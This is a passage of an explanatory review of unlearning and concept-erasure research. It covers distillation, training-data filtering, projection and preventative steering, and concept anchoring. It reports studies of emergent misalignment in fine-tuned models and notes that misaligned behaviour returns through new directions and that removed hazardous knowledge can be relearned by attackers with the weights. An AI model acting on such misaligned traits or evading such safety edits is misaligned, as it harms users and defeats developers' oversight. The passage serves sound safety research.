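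### Starting from new weights

Another option is to build a model that never stores the knowledge. In distillation, a new model (the student) learns to copy the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). If the teacher is the edited baseball model, its outputs never include the name of a winner, so a student that starts from random weights cannot learn who won.

How quickly a model relearns a subject depends more on the weights it started from than on the outputs it was trained to match. In experiments with language models, two student models learned to match the outputs of a model that had never learned a subject. The student that started from the weights of a model with the knowledge relearned it quickly, while the student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the model that had never had it.

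Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) could look at the stored knowledge directly in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*. They trained two-layer networks to detect whether any of several clauses was true, where a clause might require four particular inputs to be on at once. In these networks, the weights show which neurons detect which clause. They erased one clause in three ways:

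- Gradient ascent trains the network to do worse on the clause.
- A task vector is the change in the weights that extra training on the clause would cause. Subtracting it should have the opposite effect.
- Distillation trains a new network on the old one's outputs for data without the clause.

They then trained the networks for up to 60 more passes through the data. They counted a clause as recovered when the network detected it in 80% of the cases where it was true.

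| Erasure method | Median passes to recover when trained on the erased clause | Runs that recovered when trained only on other clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 46% |
| Task vector | 10 | 83% |
| Distillation | 17 | 0% |

After the first two methods, the weights for the erased clause pointed in almost exactly the same direction as before. When the researchers then trained these networks on other clauses, the weights moved back along the path the erasure had taken. Similarly, restoring a single constant in the autoencoders brought back a silenced output. In the distilled networks, the weights for the clause did not resemble the original ones.

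The distilled networks also failed to recover the erased clause when they trained on all the clauses, including that one. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the networks' new encoding has trouble accommodating another clause. Some of the resistance to relearning may therefore come from the networks' small size, and a large language model might have enough spare capacity to relearn the subject.

Developers can also filter hazardous text out of the training data. Deeb and Roger consider this impractical for existing models because it means repeating pretraining. For their 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained new models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. The models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens about the subject, over ten times better than existing methods applied after training,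 and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use hazardous information in the prompt.

Distillation may be the more practical of the two for companies that already use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their models, because they would only need to apply unlearning to the teacher first.

### Does knowledge have a location?

One explanation for the failures is that a model doesn't store its knowledge of a subject in a separate place. Training finds weights that help predict text, and the same weights may support many abilities. Removing one ability would then mean rebuilding much of the network, which would take an amount of compute closer to that of retraining.

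The two-layer networks suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Each clause had a visible location, yet gradient ascent left it almost unchanged. The method only had to stop the network from detecting the clause, and a small change was enough. Unlearning may often fail in language models for the same reason, since suppressing a marker takes a much smaller change than rewriting 1,000 facts.

Methods that choose more carefully what to change have also done better in language models, but they have not shown that knowledge can be cleanly separated. Much of the targeted knowledge came back after PISCES, and the strongest results come from tests with limited retraining. Some subjects are probably easier to separate than others. A fictional world has its own names, while knowledge of dangerous viruses overlaps with knowledge of vaccines, as the loss of introductory virology under RMU suggests.

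### When hiding knowledge is enough

Whether a developer needs to remove knowledge depends on what an attacker can do. If the aim is to keep a model from mentioning something to ordinary users, the facts can stay in the weights as long as the model rarely brings them up.

Hiding the knowledge can also be enough when a company keeps the weights on its own servers, because users can send prompts but can't retrain the model or switch off a projection. The edit still has to withstand jailbreaks and indirect questions, which is hard to confirm because nobody can try every possible prompt. If the company lets customers fine-tune the model, Li and colleagues suggest applying unlearning afterwards, before the model is deployed. They also suggest giving approved users, such as virologists, access to the unrestricted version.

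Hiding hazardous knowledge is not enough when a developer releases the weights openly or someone steals them. A projection that runs as extra code offers no protection, because anyone with the weights can leave it out. Retraining could undo even a projection built into the weights, and the developer can't recall the copies. It is safer to train an open model without the hazardous material. Even then, someone with enough data can teach the model the subject, and a model with a search tool may be able to look it up.

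## Does projection work better when applied during training?

Projecting out a direction during fine-tuning can stop a model from acquiring an unwanted behaviour, and the benefit can last after researchers switch the projection off. It is less effective at erasing a concept, because information learned before fine-tuning can remain in the model, and further training can bring the behaviour back through other directions.

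### What changes when the weights can adapt

The later layers of a finished model still rely on a direction after we remove it, but they can adjust if we remove it during training. A model fine-tuned on bad financial advice, for instance, might learn something narrow about finance, or it might become more likely to act like a malicious character in general. Projecting out the direction for malicious characters throughout training favors the narrow solution. But if a second direction serves the same purpose, training can strengthen that one instead.

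In a small example, an early layer writes an amount p = 1 along the malicious direction, and a later layer multiplies it by a = 0.2 and adds the result to the score of a harmful answer. Training on harmful answers would normally increase both p and a. With a projection between the two layers, the later layer receives 0 instead of p. Changing p or a then has no effect on the loss, so training leaves both unchanged. When we remove the projection after training, the direction contributes 0.2 again. Projection during training can therefore keep a model from learning more of a trait, but in this example it doesn't remove what the model had already learned.

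*LEACE* suggested building concept erasure into training, but left open whether the model would then learn to encode the concept in a completely nonlinear way. Fel and colleagues' experiment with bird photos suggests that this can happen. Quirke and Belrose studied a different case, erasing a concept from the training data, and found that LEACE at least made the concept harder to learn.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

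Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe how it works:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the task, and record how its residual-stream activations differ from the original model's.
2. Break these differences down into directions, using either a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation.
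3. For each direction, have a person or another model read the texts that activate it most, and select the directions that represent the unwanted concept.
4. Fine-tune the model while projecting out the selected directions at three layers. The projection is part of the computation, so it also applies to the gradients.
5. Remove the projection before using the model.

This method doesn't need a labelled dataset for the unwanted concept, but someone has to recognise the concept in step 3. During training, the model can still use any direction they overlook.

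One test used emergent misalignment caused by training on code with hidden security flaws. Drake and Eberstadt report in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) that CAFT reduced misalignment about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Casademunt and colleagues measured this with the projection switched off, so the models had learned less misalignment. Projecting out a misalignment direction at run time, by contrast, helps only while the edit is active.

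In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, before any harmful fine-tuning, to find the directions to remove. The model processed the same responses twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions. Projecting them out throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while projecting out the same number of random directions had no effect.

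However, Nadaf's model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data. Riché and colleagues point out that a learning rate of zero would prevent emergent misalignment too, so a fair test has to check that the model still learns what it should. The narrow behaviour was bad, so failing to learn it is no loss here, but the result doesn't show that projection can block unwanted learning while letting the model learn what is wanted.

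Nadaf also tested editing after training. Three different edits to the weights of already misaligned models all left the tendency in place. In the clearest case, about 97% of the signal that carries the tendency formed again inside the subspace the edit had cleared.

Removing the direction only from the gradients doesn't work either. When Nadaf applied the projection to the weight gradients instead of the activations, misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the projection. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) removed the component along an "evil" direction from the gradients at every layer while training a model on malicious answers. The model scored 89.6 out of 100 for evil, compared with 90.0 after ordinary training. The example with p and a suggests a reason. Blocking the gradient along the direction stops training from increasing p directly, but the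 later layer still receives p and can learn a larger a.

### Adding the direction instead of deleting it

Preventative steering adds the unwanted direction to a model's activations during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. Chen and colleagues introduced it in 2025 in Anthropic's work on persona vectors, which are difference-in-means vectors for character traits such as evil or sycophancy. The edit is x' = x + εv, where x is the activation, v is the persona vector and ε sets the strength. If the training data would push the model toward the trait, the added vector already supplies some of that shift, so fine-tuning changes the weights less to produce it.

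To compare this with projection, suppose a model's activations have a component of 1 along v before training, and a component of 4 would fit the training data best. In a simplified picture, training adjusts the model until the edited component is 4.

| Edit during training | Component after training, with the edit removed |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Add 3 | 1 |
| Add 5 | −1 |
| Subtract 3 | 7 |
| Project out | 1 |

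A large enough addition makes training push the component below its original value, so preventative steering can weaken a trait the model already has. Grant and colleagues observed this in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had already made malicious. When they trained it further on malicious answers, its evil score ended up 61 points lower with steering than without.

When training started from the ordinary model, steering reduced the final score from 91.7 to 33.3 on extremely malicious data and from 34.3 to 1.3 on milder data. Afterwards, the steered model's activations extended less far along the evil vector than the original model's, as expected from the table. Steering with a random vector of the same length gave almost no protection.

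When Grant and colleagues removed the gradient's component along the evil vector during steering, the score rose from 23.6 to 43.2, still well below an unprotected model's score. Some of the protection must therefore come from other effects of the added vector, which the simplified picture leaves out.

Preventative steering also interferes with other learning. Grant and colleagues wrote all the malicious training answers in capital letters to test whether the model could learn to write in capitals without becoming malicious. Without steering, 99.4% of its text was in capitals. At the strength used above, this fell to 50.8%. Stronger steering prevented nearly all of the evil but also blocked the capitals. Results also varied by trait, with the hallucination score only falling from 99.3 to 86.0.

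The "subtract 3" row suggests that pushing a model away from a trait during training can backfire. Drake and Eberstadt pushed Qwen models away from a misalignment direction while fine-tuning them on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-parameter one. Using random directions instead caused no increase.

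Drake and Eberstadt have a different explanation. They think the misalignment direction is a shortcut for learning insecure code, so blocking it helps, but that it is only one part of a more spread-out solution for learning to give openly harmful advice. Either way, the experiment subtracted a fixed amount along the direction. A projection deletes whatever training adds along the direction, so the model can't compensate by writing more of it. The model could still compensate along other directions, as we would expect from their explanation.

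Riché and colleagues compared preventative steering with CAFT on nine tasks. Each task taught one wanted and one unwanted trait, such as answering in French and giving dangerous advice about extreme sports. On average, preventative steering was among the best existing methods at suppressing the unwanted trait while keeping the wanted one, and CAFT did worse. But the uncertainty was large, and on four tasks the researchers reported the best of three versions of preventative steering. They also modified CAFT by taking its directions from a model trained only on the unwanted trait. The comparison is some evidence for preventative steering, but it doesn't settle which method is better.

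### Can the behaviour return through other directions?

*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. They used a sparse autoencoder to find 20 features at layer 20 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that could both cause and suppress misalignment. They then fine-tuned the model on bad advice. During training, they added a penalty to the loss whenever a feature moved further in the misaligned direction than in the original model, but did not project the features out.

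After one pass through the training data, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93% on average across six subjects. The model was only about 4% worse at the narrow task, and slightly more of its answers were incoherent. With more passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned, even when the penalty was strong.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu investigated how it came back:

- They froze all the layers after layer 20. Misalignment still returned, so it didn't depend on later layers learning to get around the penalty.
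- While the misaligned model was writing, they replaced its activations at layer 20 with the original model's. This eliminated the misalignment, so the signal must already have been present at that layer.
- They searched layer 20 again and found new features that could control misalignment. Penalising these as well as the original 20 kept misalignment lower during long training.

The behaviour had apparently moved to other directions in the same layer. Projecting out the original 20 directions would probably leave the same gap, because it wouldn't affect the new directions. Low misalignment after a short fine-tuning run is therefore weak evidence that a longer run would be safe. Researchers could repeat the search during training and add new directions as they appear, though each addition risks more damage to unrelated capabilities.

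In the bird experiment, the concept survived in a nonlinear form instead, possibly because LEACE leaves no linear information about the concept at the edited layer, whereas a penalty on 20 features leaves thousands of other linear directions available. Two experiments on such different models can't establish a general rule, but they show why we need to test for both linear and nonlinear re-encoding.

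Adding a direction during training doesn't rule out this problem. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), a vector that controls refusal had less effect on a model after training with that vector added. A new vector computed from the trained model also had less effect, but the drop was smaller, so refusal may have partly moved to a different direction. More generally, training a model against a probe can change how it encodes a concept.

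### Reserving a place for the concept

Another approach is to choose a concept's direction before training starts. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) train a network to place a concept along a chosen direction, so that they can delete the concept later without having to find its direction. This training doesn't penalise the network for representing the concept, so it puts less pressure on the network to encode the concept elsewhere.

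They tested the method on autoencoders that compress a colour's red, green and blue values into four or five numbers and then reconstruct the colour. The concept to delete was red, and its reserved direction v was the first of those numbers. The autoencoder scales each compressed vector z to length one. Besides the reconstruction error, the training loss includes two terms:

- For examples labelled red, the loss adds a multiple of 1 − z·v, which is zero when z points exactly along v.
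- For all examples, the loss adds a penalty when different colours have nearly identical vectors, which spreads them out.

Only about 83 of the 96,064 training examples had the red label.

Fraser and Wielopolski then deleted red either by projecting out v at run time or by setting the weights that write and read the first number to zero. The table shows how much each edit increased the mean squared error, which was close to zero beforehand. In the isolated design, extra loss terms push all colours away from the reserved direction, most strongly early in training, so that nothing else depends on it.

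| Design | Edit | Red | Cyan | Lime, purple, black, grey, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Projection | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Basic | Deleted weights | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Isolated | Projection | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Isolated | Deleted weights | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If the network output medium grey instead of red, each of the three colour values would be off by 0.5, for a mean squared error of 0.25. If it output a random colour, the mean squared error would average 1/3. The measured errors are close to these values, so the network's output had lost most or all of its information about red.

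In the basic design, deleting the weights also ruined cyan, the opposite of red, because the network had used the same number for both. For permanent deletion, training therefore has to reserve a direction for the concept and also keep other concepts out of it.

The table shows some of the best networks from 60 training runs of each design. Across runs, deleting weights in the isolated design was less consistently selective than projection in the basic design. The damage also extended to colours similar to red, and it increased with their similarity.

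These networks are far smaller and simpler than a language model, and colours are much easier to label than deception. Fraser and Wielopolski suggest models the size of GPT-2 as a longer-term test. They don't know which layers of a transformer to anchor, or whether the concept could bypass the reserved direction through the residual stream. Abstract concepts may need a larger share of labelled examples, and anchoring many concepts at once might make training harder. Even at the share used for red, a trillion-token training set would need about 900 million labelled tokens per concept, so most of the labelling would have to be automatic.

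Deletion might also leave traces. Fraser and Wielopolski note that the edit might make the vectors for red unusually short before the network scales them to length one, which could reveal what was removed. They tested the edit with the network's existing decoder, so a newly trained decoder might recover more.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a related method that adds concept labels to the training data and fixes the meaning of each concept variable before training begins. This could make a concept easier to find, but reserving a variable for it doesn't by itself stop later layers from inferring the concept again from the text.
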